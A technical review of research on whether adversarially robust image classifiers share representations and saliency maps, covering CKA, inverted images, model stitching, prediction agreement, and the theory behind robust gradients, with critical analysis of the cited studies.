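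Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, used inverted images to compare networks trained on ImageNet. Across nine architectures, CKA averaged 0.67 on natural validation images but was much lower on inverted images, which showed that much of the apparent similarity came from features that occur together. Similarity between architectures increased when they made the networks more robust, which led them to the modified universality hypothesis. Jones hoped that studying one robust network closely could teach researchers about every other network.

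They also found that the representations of robust and standard networks overlap asymmetrically, and the inverted images suggest the direction of the asymmetry. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) shows examples from both kinds of network. Images inverted from standard networks look almost exactly like the seed, with the target's features hidden in changes too small to see. Those from robust networks visibly contain parts of the target, such as the fins and texture of a fish but not the dark water behind it. Because a robust network barely reacts to small changes, it will mostly respond to the seed when given an image inverted from a standard network. A standard network given an image inverted from a robust one can use the visible fins. Standard networks therefore probably use many of the features that robust networks use,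 along with fragile ones of their own.

The visible content also makes the main result harder to interpret. If an inverted image contains a recognisable fish, almost any competent network will represent it as a fish. Jones reports that as an architecture became more robust, its similarity to every other architecture rose, however robust the other was. This held even for standard networks, which had not changed. So some of the increase between two robust networks may come from inverted images that are more informative to any network. Keeping one network's inverted images fixed and varying only the second network's robustness would separate this effect from that of the second network's own robustness.

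### Repeated training, other losses and shared data

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) gives a partial answer with a closely related method called STIR, published at about the same time. STIR makes inverted images with one network, passes both the originals and the inverted versions through a second network, and computes CKA between the second network's two sets of activations. A high score means that images with similar representations in the first network also have similar representations in the second.

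For pairs of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights, STIR was 0.61 or 0.56 with standard training, depending on which network supplied the inverted images. With adversarial training it was 0.93 or 0.94. Plain CKA on natural images did not reveal this difference, since it was 0.97 for the standard pair and 0.94 for the adversarially trained pair. At least for representations, then, adversarial training greatly reduces the effect of the random seed.

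Nanda and colleagues then compared ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG16 and VGG19, each trained from two seeds. Even networks with different architectures had high scores after adversarial training. Pairs of ResNets had high scores when both networks had the same kind of training and lower scores when one was robust and the other standard. This drop is some evidence that visible content in the inverted images does not fully explain the scores, since otherwise a standard network should have done nearly as well as a robust one.

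Networks trained with different adversarial losses, however, had only moderate STIR scores, although they withstood perturbations about equally well. This is a problem for the broad form of the modified universality hypothesis, which is supposed to hold regardless of training settings. One particular way of making networks robust, rather than robustness itself, may lead them to similar representations. Santos and colleagues' comparisons across architectures can't rule this out either, because they always kept the training method fixed.

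The networks in these comparisons were also usually trained on the same images and labels. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) varied how much data and how much of the task two models shared. It counted each class as a separate task, so two CIFAR-10 classifiers with eight classes in common share more of their task than two with only three. Similarity tended to rise with both kinds of overlap, most clearly among classifiers.

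We should therefore expect any networks trained on ImageNet to have some of the 0.67 similarity that Jones reports on natural images. But shared data and labels can't explain why similarity rises with robustness, because standard networks share them too. Nanda and colleagues also compared a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Adversarial training increased the two networks' shared invariances in all layers, so it can make networks more alike even when the data sets differ.

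Inverted images are a kind of model metamer, an image that differs from the original but produces nearly the same activations. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) compared metamers between models in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. According to Klabunde and colleagues' summary of that work, a network can recognise metamers generated from early layers of another network with the same architecture, and adversarial training makes this easier. This adds to the evidence on repeated training but provides little evidence about different architectures.

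### More data sets and more measures

Jones and colleagues ran all their experiments on ImageNet and drew much of their evidence from CKA. Klabunde and colleagues tested whether the hypothesis depends on either choice. They used seven convolutional networks on ImageNet, four on ImageNet100 (a 100-class subset), and seven on CIFAR-10. They compared only networks trained with the same L2 limit ε. The largest limit was 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on the other two datasets. A change of length 3 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture moves each colour value by about two levels out of 255.

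They added three measures to CKA, all applied to the penultimate layer:

- Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance.
- Jaccard similarity finds the ten images that each network represents as most similar to a given image, and divides the number in both lists by the number in at least one. Two lists with five images in common score 5/15, or 0.33.
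- Representation topology divergence compares the shapes the data form in each representation, such as clusters and loops.

On ImageNet, similarity on regular images rose with ε under all four measures. This supports the result of Jones and colleagues and makes it unlikely that their result was an artifact of CKA. On ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, only Jaccard similarity correlated significantly with ε. On inverted images, similarity rose with ε for every data set. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that robustness alone does not make networks universal and the data set also matters.

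The quality of the networks weakens some of these comparisons. The table gives the accuracy of the ImageNet networks on unmodified images, in per cent. A dash marks a combination that Klabunde and colleagues did not report.

| Network | ε = 0 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 67.4 | 65.5 | 62.3 | 53.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 74.1 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 62.8 |
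| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 77.0 | 76.2 | 75.1 | 73.4 | 66.9 |
| Wide ResNet-50-4 | 77.9 | 77.1 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 69.7 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.3 | – | 59.7 | 72.5 | 65.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.4 | – | – | 60.1 | 66.1 |
| VGG-16 | 73.7 | 68.5 | 68.3 | 66.3 | 56.8 |

The DenseNet-161 trained at ε = 1 looks like a failed training run. It classified only 13.3% of images correctly under attack, compared with 55.7% to 67.4% for the other six networks trained at ε = 1. It also did worse than the DenseNet-161 trained at ε = 3, although accuracy should fall as ε grows. DenseNet-161 appears in six of the 21 pairs at ε = 1, so more than a quarter of the comparisons there include a barely robust network. ResNeXt-50 at ε = 0.5 has a milder version of the same problem. The comparison between ε = 0 and ε = 3 is safer, because it includes all seven networks and none has an obviously failed run.

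The CIFAR-10 networks are even weaker. With standard training, the Wide ResNet-50-4 classified 82.5% of test images correctly, whereas Mądry and colleagues' widened ResNet had reached 95.2%. At ε = 1, accuracies ranged from 57.5% for ResNeXt-50 to 86.1% for ResNet-18. Networks that differ this much in accuracy have probably not learned equally good features, so poor training may partly explain why CIFAR-10 shows no trend. ImageNet100 doesn't have this problem, but its four networks give only six pairs at each ε, and their similarity was already high, so a small but real increase could easily go undetected.

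Klabunde and colleagues also describe making each inverted image in three steps, whereas Jones's code uses 2,000. Stopping early leaves more of the seed in the picture, and two networks can agree about the seed for the same reasons they agree about any photograph. The trend with ε may hold despite this difference, but I would not compare the sizes of the scores in the two studies.

### Agreement between predictions

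If robust networks were close to interchangeable, they should usually assign a photograph to the same class. Reznik and colleagues had to search for images on which robust networks disagree. Klabunde and colleagues instead used regular images and measured the share that two networks put in the same class. Average agreement fell as ε rose. The full lists of class probabilities did not converge either, and similarity varied more from pair to pair, with some pairs much closer than others.

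Part of this fall follows from lower accuracy. If two networks have accuracies *a* and *b* that add up to more than 1, their agreement must lie in the range

$$a+b-1 \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1-|a-b|$$

For ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50-2, this allows agreement anywhere from 53% to 99% at ε = 0 and from 30% to 96% at ε = 3. If the two networks' successes were independent, both would be right on 58% of images at ε = 0 but only 42% at ε = 3. Agreement can therefore drop a lot without the networks becoming less alike in any interesting sense.

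Klabunde and colleagues found that agreement was well below the upper limit set by accuracy, so the networks could have agreed more often without being any less accurate. Agreement also increased relative to the possible range, though they gave this little weight because the lower limit describes an unlikely situation. Their results rule out the strict claim that robust networks make nearly identical predictions, but are weaker evidence that robust networks have become less similar. How often two networks choose the same wrong class when both are wrong would be more informative, since accuracy alone can't produce that kind of agreement.

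On inverted images, agreement between predictions rose with ε on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, probably in large part because the images' appearance changed. A standard network classifies its own inverted image as the target, but another network usually detects only the seed's features, so the two are unlikely to agree. At higher ε, the target's features are visible in the image, which makes agreement much more likely.

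To find out why similar representations led to different predictions, Klabunde and colleagues looked separately at the images on which pairs of ε = 3 networks agreed and disagreed. CKA, Procrustes and the topological measure showed more similar representations where the networks disagreed, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Jaccard similarity was lower for these images, but by less than one neighbour out of ten.

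That left the final layer, which turns the representation into class scores. They removed it from each ε = 3 network, kept the other weights fixed, and trained a new one on the standard ImageNet training set for 30 epochs. The new networks were less accurate and less robust, but they agreed more with one another than either the original robust networks or standard networks did. The exceptions were pairs that included the ResNet-18, whose new final layer performed poorly.

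Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original final layers had too little time to converge, because earlier layers tend to converge first during training. This is possible, but the new layers also had an easier task, since they were trained on unmodified images rather than adversarial ones. Retraining the final layers on PGD images for the same 30 epochs would show whether extra time is enough to make the predictions more similar. The experiment does show that the representations share enough information to support more similar predictions.

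### Joining two networks together

Stitching is a more practical test of whether two representations are alike. It joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and measures how well the combination works. With *f* for the front network, cut after layer *i*, and *g* for the end network, cut after layer *j*, the stitched network is

$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big)$$

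The transformation *T*, the only part that is trained, maps one set of activations to the other. It is usually affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, so that it can't do much of the classification itself.

Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched robust and standard ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, using a trained transformation *T* to connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. When they trained *T* on unmodified images, the stitched networks kept their ordinary accuracy wherever the cut was, even if only one of the two networks was robust. But two robust networks joined this way lost their robustness when the cut was in the first half. When they trained *T* adversarially, two robust networks could be joined at any layer without losing accuracy or robustness.

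Different research groups trained these robust networks with different methods, so the result supports the modified universality hypothesis more strongly than the moderate scores Nanda and colleagues found for networks trained with different losses. But the main experiments used a single architecture, and a trained translation layer can compensate for differences between networks that would still affect their attribution maps.

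The results for mixed pairs suggest that similarity is easy to find in the penultimate layer. The last few layers of a standard network could replace those of a robust one with hardly any loss of robustness. Even the last layers of a network trained on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, worked on CIFAR-10 pictures once *T* had been trained. Balogh and Jelasity's explanation is that late layers in any ten-class network group images into ten clusters, whatever the pictures show, and clusters are easy to match. Robust and standard networks differed most in the middle layers.

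Jones and colleagues and Klabunde and colleagues measured similarity at the penultimate layer. Santos and colleagues' layer-by-layer attributions fit the same pattern, since standard networks agreed about as well as robust ones by the last block. So a high similarity score at the end of the network is weak evidence about how two networks computed their final representations from the pixels.

The finding that late layers are interchangeable is compatible with Klabunde and colleagues' conclusion that predictions diverge in the final layer. Stitching includes a newly trained layer that adapts one network to the other, much as the new final layers did in their experiment. Both studies found that the end of a network is easy to match after some retraining, but neither found that it matches without retraining.

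### From activations to attribution maps

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior* (2019) describes a deep network as a linear classifier applied to learned features. The score for class *k* is then a weighted sum of the penultimate activations φ(*x*), with weights *w*<sub>k</sub> and a constant *b*<sub>k</sub>, and its input gradient follows from the chain rule:

$$S_k(x) = w_k\cdot\varphi(x)+b_k \qquad\qquad \nabla_x S_k(x) = J_\varphi(x)^{\top} w_k$$

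A saliency map uses the final weights *w*<sub>k</sub> and *J*<sub>φ</sub>(*x*), the matrix of derivatives of every activation with respect to every pixel. CKA measures neither, because it uses only the values of φ at the test images.

Networks with identical representations can have very different saliency maps if their final weights differ. Suppose two cat detectors share a representation with one neuron for ears and one for tails, but the first network's "cat" score uses only the ear neuron and the second's uses only the tail neuron. Their CKA is 1, and they will give the same answer for most photographs of cats, but the first network's saliency map highlights the ears and the second's highlights the tail. Since Klabunde and colleagues traced disagreements between real robust networks to the final layer, differences in *w*<sub>k</sub> probably also lower the agreement between those networks'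 maps.

Two networks can have different derivatives even if their final weights match. If an activation equals the brightness *x* of a pixel in one network and *x* + 0.01 sin(1000*x*) in the other, the two values never differ by more than 0.01, so CKA would be almost exactly 1. But the derivative of the first is always 1, while the derivative of the second, 1 + 10 cos(1000*x*), ranges from −9 to 11.

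Balogh and Jelasity found something comparable in real networks when they stitched a robust network to itself. They cut the network in two, rejoined the parts with a new affine layer, and trained only that layer for ordinary accuracy. The network became more accurate but much less robust. Its response to small changes in the image had changed, even though the activations before the cut were the same.

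CKA at the penultimate layer of a ResNet also doesn't directly compare where each filter responds, because that layer contains each filter's average activation over all positions. Two networks may have the same average for a filter that responds to fur, even if one responds mainly to a dog's head and the other to its back. CKA at this layer would treat them as identical, although an attribution map is meant to show that difference.

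In practice, representations and gradients do seem to be related. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* reports that perturbations transfer more easily between vision models with more similar representations, which would be surprising if their gradients had nothing in common. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames on Data* (2022) used "frame CKA", a version of CKA that examines representations at a finer scale, and again found that similarity between architectures increased with the ε used in training. For example, networks trained at ε = 3 and ε = 5 were more alike than networks trained at ε = 0.1 and ε = 5.

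The comparisons on inverted images come closest of these to comparing attribution maps. Each step of an inversion follows the derivative of the first network's activations with respect to the pixels, so the resulting image contains changes to which that network is sensitive. If a second network also represents this image much as it represents the target, it must respond to many of the same changes. But as with sensitivity maps, the two networks could respond most strongly to different pixels.

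## Theoretical reasons to expect convergence

Santos and colleagues report correlations and give a short proof that equally robust linear classifiers have the same saliency maps. The proof builds on *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019), but it needs a condition that nearly assumes the conclusion. A more promising explanation is that robust training moves every network towards the same gradient, which depends on the data, not the architecture.

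### The angle between an image and its gradient

A linear classifier with two classes chooses between them by the sign of *x*·*z*, the sum of the pixels *x* weighted by *z*. The gradient of this sum with respect to *x* is *z* for every image. Etmann and colleagues define the robustness ρ(*x*) as the length of the shortest change to *x* that alters the predicted class. For this classifier, ρ(*x*) is the Euclidean distance from *x* to the decision boundary, the set of images whose weighted sum is zero.

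Suppose *x*·*z* is positive. A change *e* alters the class when *e*·*z* falls below −*x*·*z*. Among all changes of a given length, the one that points directly against *z* lowers the total most, by ‖*e*‖‖*z*‖. The distance to the boundary is therefore

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|x\cdot z|}{\lVert z\rVert} = \lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\delta|$$

where δ is the angle between the image and the gradient. For a given image, a more robust linear classifier must have a gradient that looks more like the image or its photographic negative.

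Real classifiers also add constants, which weaken this link. With a constant *b*, the distance becomes |*x*·*z* + *b*|/‖*z*‖, which can differ from |*x*·*z*|/‖*z*‖ by up to |*b*|/‖*z*‖. Subtracting the average photograph from every image and adjusting *b* to compensate also changes the angle between image and gradient, without changing any predictions or distances.

Networks have constants in every layer. Etmann and colleagues prove that the class score of a ReLU network splits exactly into two parts:

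$$S(x) = x\cdot\nabla_x S(x) + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial b_k}$$

The first part is the sum of the input × gradient map, and the second comes from the constants *b*<sub>k</sub>. Without these constants, a version of the linear result holds for the network. This version replaces the true distance with an estimate that treats the network as linear near *x*, and uses the gradient of the difference between the scores of the predicted class and its closest rival.

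To test how much of this carries over to trained networks, they trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven strengths of a penalty on the squared input gradient, which makes networks more robust without adversarial training. They measured alignment as |*x*·*g*|/‖*g*‖, where *x* is the image and *g* is the gradient of the predicted class's score. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both data sets, though it levelled off on MNIST. Within a single ImageNet network, however, an image's robustness had no visible relation to its alignment. The linear result therefore describes the average trend as a network becomes more robust, but it doesn't predict which photographs will have image-like maps.

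### From equal robustness to equal maps

Santos and colleagues compare two linear classifiers that are about equally robust at *x*. Write *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> for their gradients, scaled to length 1. Equal robustness means that |*x*·*u*<sub>1</sub>| and |*x*·*u*<sub>2</sub>| are nearly equal. If both gradients are also within 90 degrees of the image, both products are positive, and

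$$x\cdot(u_1-u_2) \approx 0$$

They argue that if this holds for all vectors *x*, then *u*<sub>1</sub> − *u*<sub>2</sub> must be close to zero, so the saliency maps must be approximately the same.

The condition "for all vectors *x*" is crucial, because two classifiers can be equally robust at a single image and still have very different gradients there. Take the two-pixel image *x* = (1, 0) and the gradients (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Both classifiers assign *x* to the same class with a robustness of 0.6, but the cosine of their gradients is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. The saliency maps are identical in this example because they drop the minus sign, but they can differ when there is a third pixel. For *x* = (1, 0, 0), the gradients (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) again give a robustness of 0.6, but the saliency maps rank the three pixels in opposite orders, with a Spearman correlation of −1.

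Equal robustness at *x* fixes only the cosine between each gradient and the image, which leaves the gradients almost entirely free to differ for images of realistic size. If the values in a CIFAR-10 image are typically half of full brightness, the image has a length of about 28. Suppose a linear classifier without a constant has a robustness of 1, the largest L2 limit that Klabunde and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The cosine between image and gradient is then 1/28, or about 0.036. The gradients of two such classifiers would share this component, but it would add only 0.036², or about 0.0013, to the cosine between them.

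Two linear classifiers with the same robustness at every possible input must have the same gradient direction. This condition already requires their decision boundaries to be identical, because the boundary is the set of inputs with zero robustness, and a linear classifier's boundary determines its gradient direction. Matching robustness at as many independent images as an image has pixel values would also be enough, because every image constrains the same two gradients. This doesn't work for networks because their gradients change from image to image, so each image gives only one equation for thousands of unknown values.

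Santos and colleagues connect the proof to their experiments on the grounds that their adversarially trained networks are similarly robust, but they measured only average accuracy under FGSM. Two networks can each classify half of the attacked images correctly without being equally robust on any single image.

Average accuracy also gives the wrong prediction for standard networks. On RIVAL-10, the accuracies of the three SGD-trained networks under attack were within 3.0 percentage points of one another, compared with 5.4 points for the three PGD-trained networks. If similar accuracy under attack implied similar maps, the SGD-trained networks should have agreed at least as well. Their maps agreed less for five of the six attribution methods. (Accuracies this close to zero could hide larger differences in robustness.)

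The 90-degree condition is doubtful too. For the ImageNet network that Etmann and colleagues examined, the median of *x*·*g*/‖*g*‖ was approximately zero, so for about half the images the gradient pointed more than 90 degrees away from the image.

Their linear result does support a weaker claim. As linear classifiers become more robust at an image, their gradients move closer to the image (or its negative) and therefore to one another, even if the classifiers aren't equally robust. At realistic levels of robustness, however, the gradients remain far from the image.

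### Sensitivity along and away from natural images

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose a better target in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. Perceptually aligned gradients follow structures a person would notice, and robust networks tend to have them.

Most combinations of pixel values look like static, so natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Srinivas and colleagues model natural images as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Turning a dog's head slightly moves a photograph of the dog along this surface, while adding a little static moves it off the surface. Any gradient *g* at the photograph therefore splits into a part *g*<sub>on</sub> along the surface and a part *g*<sub>off</sub> perpendicular to it.

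If small random noise *u* has variance σ² in every pixel, the output changes by about *g*·*u*, and the average squared change is σ²‖*g*‖². Keeping only the noise that leaves the surface, *u*<sub>off</sub>, gives σ²‖*g*<sub>off</sub>‖². Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,(\text{change in output from } u_{\text{off}})^2}{\mathbb{E}\,(\text{change in output from } u)^2}$$

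Srinivas and colleagues call a model off-manifold robust if it barely responds to noise that moves an image off the data manifold. The gradient of such a model must lie almost entirely along the manifold.

This limits the gradient to a subspace but does not determine its direction within that subspace. Two otherwise unrelated gradients in the same 128-dimensional subspace would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.09 of zero, well below the values Wang and colleagues measured between robust networks on CIFAR-10.

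The Bayes-optimal classifier supplies a direction. This is the best possible classifier, which knows how probable every image is within every class. By Bayes' rule, its gradient for class *y* is

$$\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\mid y) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x\mid j)$$

Each term on the right is a direction that makes the image more typical of some class, and all these directions run along the surface. If the background has the same distribution in every class, it contributes equally to every term and cancels out. The gradient is then zero on the background and highlights only the parts of the image that distinguish the classes. The background doesn't cancel out when it is informative, as water is for ships. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that data sets with many varied classes may have no uninformative background.

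This formula does not depend on architecture, so if a robust ResNet and a robust transformer both had gradients close to the Bayes-optimal gradient, their gradients would also be close to each other.

The argument that robust training brings networks towards this gradient is informal. Standard training uses only natural images, so its loss hardly limits how a network responds away from the surface. A penalty on the squared length of the gradient applies equally to *g*<sub>on</sub> and *g*<sub>off</sub>. But shrinking *g*<sub>on</sub> makes it harder to tell the classes apart, whereas shrinking *g*<sub>off</sub> does not increase the loss on natural images. Training with this penalty should therefore remove *g*<sub>off</sub> first. Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous proof of this.

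Their experiments show the expected order. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, random noise or L2 PGD training, each at many strengths and with ten random seeds. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to make a 128-dimensional estimate of the surface at each image. Networks with little robust training responded more to noise off the surface than to noise along it. As the training strength increased, the response to off-surface noise fell steadily while the response to on-surface noise stayed roughly constant. At high strengths the on-surface response also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply.

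Srinivas and colleagues wanted to measure how close each network's gradient is to the Bayes-optimal gradient, which nobody can compute for photographs. As a substitute, they used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, to estimate the direction of change that makes an image more probable. They compared this direction with each network's gradient using LPIPS, which measures how similarly the image-recognition network AlexNet responds to two pictures. Similarity rose with the strength of robust training, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. It also fell for the most heavily trained networks on a version of ImageNet with 64-by-64-pixel images. Srinivas and colleagues call these networks excessively robust because they ignore even changes that should affect the class.

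The substitute differs from the Bayes-optimal gradient because the direction that makes a photograph of a bird more probable includes improvements to the background, which the Bayes-optimal gradient would leave out. A separate test on MNIST partly addresses this. In that test, the letter "A" appeared above or below each digit, where it carried no information about the label. A standard ResNet-18 was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training made this difference much larger.

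Off-manifold robustness is also a weaker property than it sounds, because far more dimensions lie off the estimated surface than along it. A CIFAR-10 image has 2,944 dimensions off the surface and 128 along it, and the experiments appear to use noise of equal length in both. If a network responds equally to both kinds of noise, *g*<sub>off</sub> accounts for 2,944/3,072, or 96%, of the gradient's squared length. The share is still 85% if off-surface noise has half the effect of on-surface noise, and it falls to half only when on-surface noise has nearly five times the effect of off-surface noise.

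These shares may explain why standard networks disagree, a question that Santos and colleagues leave unanswered. Suppose the on-surface parts of two networks' gradients are identical, the off-surface parts are unrelated, and the on-surface part accounts for a share *s* of each gradient's squared length. The cosine between the gradients is then *s*. For standard networks, which respond more to off-surface noise, *s* would be below 0.04, and the gradients would look unrelated despite their identical on-surface parts. If robust training raised *s* to 0.5, the cosine would also be 0.5.

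This is close to the modest explanation that adversarial training mainly removes fine detail that differs between networks. One test is to use the autoencoder to remove the off-surface parts of standard networks' gradients. If the networks already agree along the surface, their gradients should then become much more similar.

### The gradient that adversarial training favours

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) derive a target from a robust training objective instead of from geometry. PGD training rewards a network for giving a perturbed image *x*′ the correct class probabilities for the original *x*. They regard this as a mistake because the correct probabilities can change slightly between *x* and *x*′. Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the network's probabilities at *x*′ with the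 correct ones at *x*′ and takes the worst case within ε of *x*.

Write *p* for the correct probabilities, *q* for the network's, and *y*\* for the most probable class. One version of SCORE measures the error at a point by adding up |*p* − *q*| over the classes. Assume that the network gives *y*\* too little probability and every other class too much. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the error equals 2(*p*(*y*\*|*x*) − *q*(*y*\*|*x*)). The worst small perturbation raises this by 2ε times a norm of the difference between the two gradients, much as an FGSM perturbation raises a loss. Pang and colleagues therefore obtain, for small ε,

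$$\text{SCORE} \approx \text{standard error} + 2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \nabla_x p(y^*\mid x) - \nabla_x q(y^*\mid x)\big\rVert$$

The norm is the Euclidean length for an L2 limit and the sum of absolute values for an L-infinity limit. Minimising SCORE therefore favours networks whose gradients match the correct one in direction and length, whatever their architecture.

How much this explains depends on the correct probabilities. Pang and colleagues note that ordinary training labels, which give one class a probability of 1 and the rest 0, always satisfy the assumption about *y*\*. But if the probability of "dog" is 1 for every image near *x*, the gradient of that probability is zero there. The formula then favors a small gradient and gives no reason for two networks' gradients to point the same way. It favors a shared direction only if the correct probabilities vary from image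 to image, as they might for an animal that could be a dog or a wolf.

PGD training also minimises a different quantity, *R*<sub>PGD</sub>, and the connection to SCORE is indirect:

$$|\text{SCORE} - C| \le \sqrt{2R_{\text{PGD}}}$$

The constant *C* measures how much the correct probabilities change within ε. Lowering *R*<sub>PGD</sub> confines SCORE to a narrower range around *C*, but the gradients would match at a SCORE of zero. In a one-dimensional example, SCORE fell for about the first 100 training steps and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. The network had become smoother than the correct probabilities. Pang and colleagues don't claim that this account of robust gradients is conclusive.

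The rise in SCORE resembles the loss of alignment in excessively robust networks, and both suggest that PGD training can move a network's gradient past the Bayes-optimal one. The networks might still agree with one another, because PGD training could have its own optimum. In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial data set, for example, adversarial training makes a classifier rely on the one strong feature, even though a standard classifier is more accurate using the many weak ones. Such an optimum would depend on the norm and on ε, so networks trained with different perturbation limits would approach different gradients.

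### How much agreement a common target implies

Two networks that are both close to a target can still differ considerably from each other. Let *t* be the target gradient, scaled to length 1, and suppose that two networks' gradients each have a cosine of *c* with it. Scaled to length 1, each gradient is a mixture of the target and an error perpendicular to it:

$$g_1 = c\,t + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,e_1 \qquad\qquad g_2 = c\,t + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,e_2$$

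The errors *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> also have length 1. Multiplying the two gradients gives

$$\cos(g_1,g_2) = c^2 + (1-c^2)\,e_1\cdot e_2$$

If the errors point in opposite directions, *e*<sub>1</sub>·*e*<sub>2</sub> is −1 and the cosine takes its lowest value, 2*c*² − 1. If the errors are perpendicular, the cosine is *c*².

| Cosine of each gradient with the target | Lowest possible cosine between the gradients | Cosine if the errors are perpendicular |
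|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

A common target therefore guarantees a positive cosine only when *c* exceeds about 0.71. The last column is more realistic than this guarantee, because unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular when there are thousands of pixel values. In that column, if two models each had a cosine of 0.7 with the target, their expected cosine with each other would be 0.49, which matches the value for PreActResNet-18 and the transformer XCiT-L12.

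We would also expect a cosine of 0.49 if both networks were far from the target and made similar errors, for example with *c* = 0.3 and *e*<sub>1</sub>·*e*<sub>2</sub> = 0.44. Convolutional networks could easily share errors because they process images in similar ways. Strong agreement between robust networks is therefore compatible with a common target but doesn't establish one.

A comparison of four networks could help to separate the two cases. If the errors are unrelated, the cosine between networks A and B is the product of their own cosines with the target, *c*<sub>A</sub>*c*<sub>B</sub>. It follows that

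$$\cos(A,B)\,\cos(C,D) = \cos(A,C)\,\cos(B,D)$$

because each side is the product of all four values of *c*. If A and B are residual networks that share errors and the other pairs do not, the left side will be larger.

These cosines are for signed gradients, and agreement between saliency maps can be weaker. Under the normal-distribution assumption used earlier, a cosine of 0.49 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.16 between saliency maps, and a cosine of 0.81 corresponds to only about 0.52. Srinivas and colleagues measured similarity to their substitute target with LPIPS, not cosine similarity, so we can't take a value of *c* from their results.

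### Robustness without adversarial training

If robust networks agree because they share a target set by the data, PGD should not be the only way to get there. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, studied networks made robust by randomized smoothing. This method averages a network's predictions over many copies of an image with random noise added. If the two most probable classes have average probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the prediction can't change within a distance of

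$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability to the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5, *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.8 and *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 0.53. PGD training gives no such guarantee. In practice, the software estimates the averages from a sample of noisy copies.

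Kaur and colleagues used a smoothed ResNet-50, trained on noisy ImageNet photographs without adversarial examples. They altered photographs in 300 small steps, each following the gradient that raised another class's score. The total change was limited to an L2 length of 40, or about 26 brightness levels out of 255 if spread evenly over the image. The smoothed network's gradients produced recognisable features of the new class, as an adversarially trained network's did, while a standard network's produced something close to noise. Adding adversarial training to the smoothed network did not greatly change the quality of the pictures.

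Averaging predictions over noisy copies could be responsible, because the gradient of a smoothed score is the SmoothGrad map of the underlying network. But the pictures were only slightly worse when Kaur and colleagues used one noisy copy per step instead of 20. Pang and colleagues take this as evidence that training on noisy images matters more than averaging. That is plausible, but if each step used fresh noise, 300 steps would still have averaged over many copies.

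Pang and colleagues also analysed training on noisy images mathematically. For noise with a small variance *v*, the loss is approximately

$$L(v) \approx L(0) + \frac{v}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_x \log q(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_x \log p(x\mid y)\big]$$

The added term is lowest when the network's gradient points opposite to the direction that makes the image more typical of its class, but the Bayes-optimal gradient includes that direction with a positive sign. The two accounts of the target therefore don't fully match, although a saliency map wouldn't show a difference in sign. Pang and colleagues also point out that the network's gradients generally can't match the direction in the formula perfectly, because a network's probabilities add up to 1 and their gradients must therefore sum to zero.

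Kaur and colleagues' main experiments used noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about 16 times the common L-infinity limit of 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment with much weaker noise showed that not all noise makes a network robust.

Srinivas and colleagues provide firmer evidence that the effect is not specific to PGD, because they measured it in their ResNet-18 experiments instead of judging it by eye. Gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and PGD training all produced the same rise and fall in similarity to the diffusion model's direction. But neither Srinivas and colleagues nor Kaur and colleagues correlated the gradients of differently trained networks with one another, and each group used a single architecture in its experiments on photographs. Nanda and colleagues found moderate similarity between the representations of networks trained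 with different adversarial losses, which is a reason to expect some disagreement.

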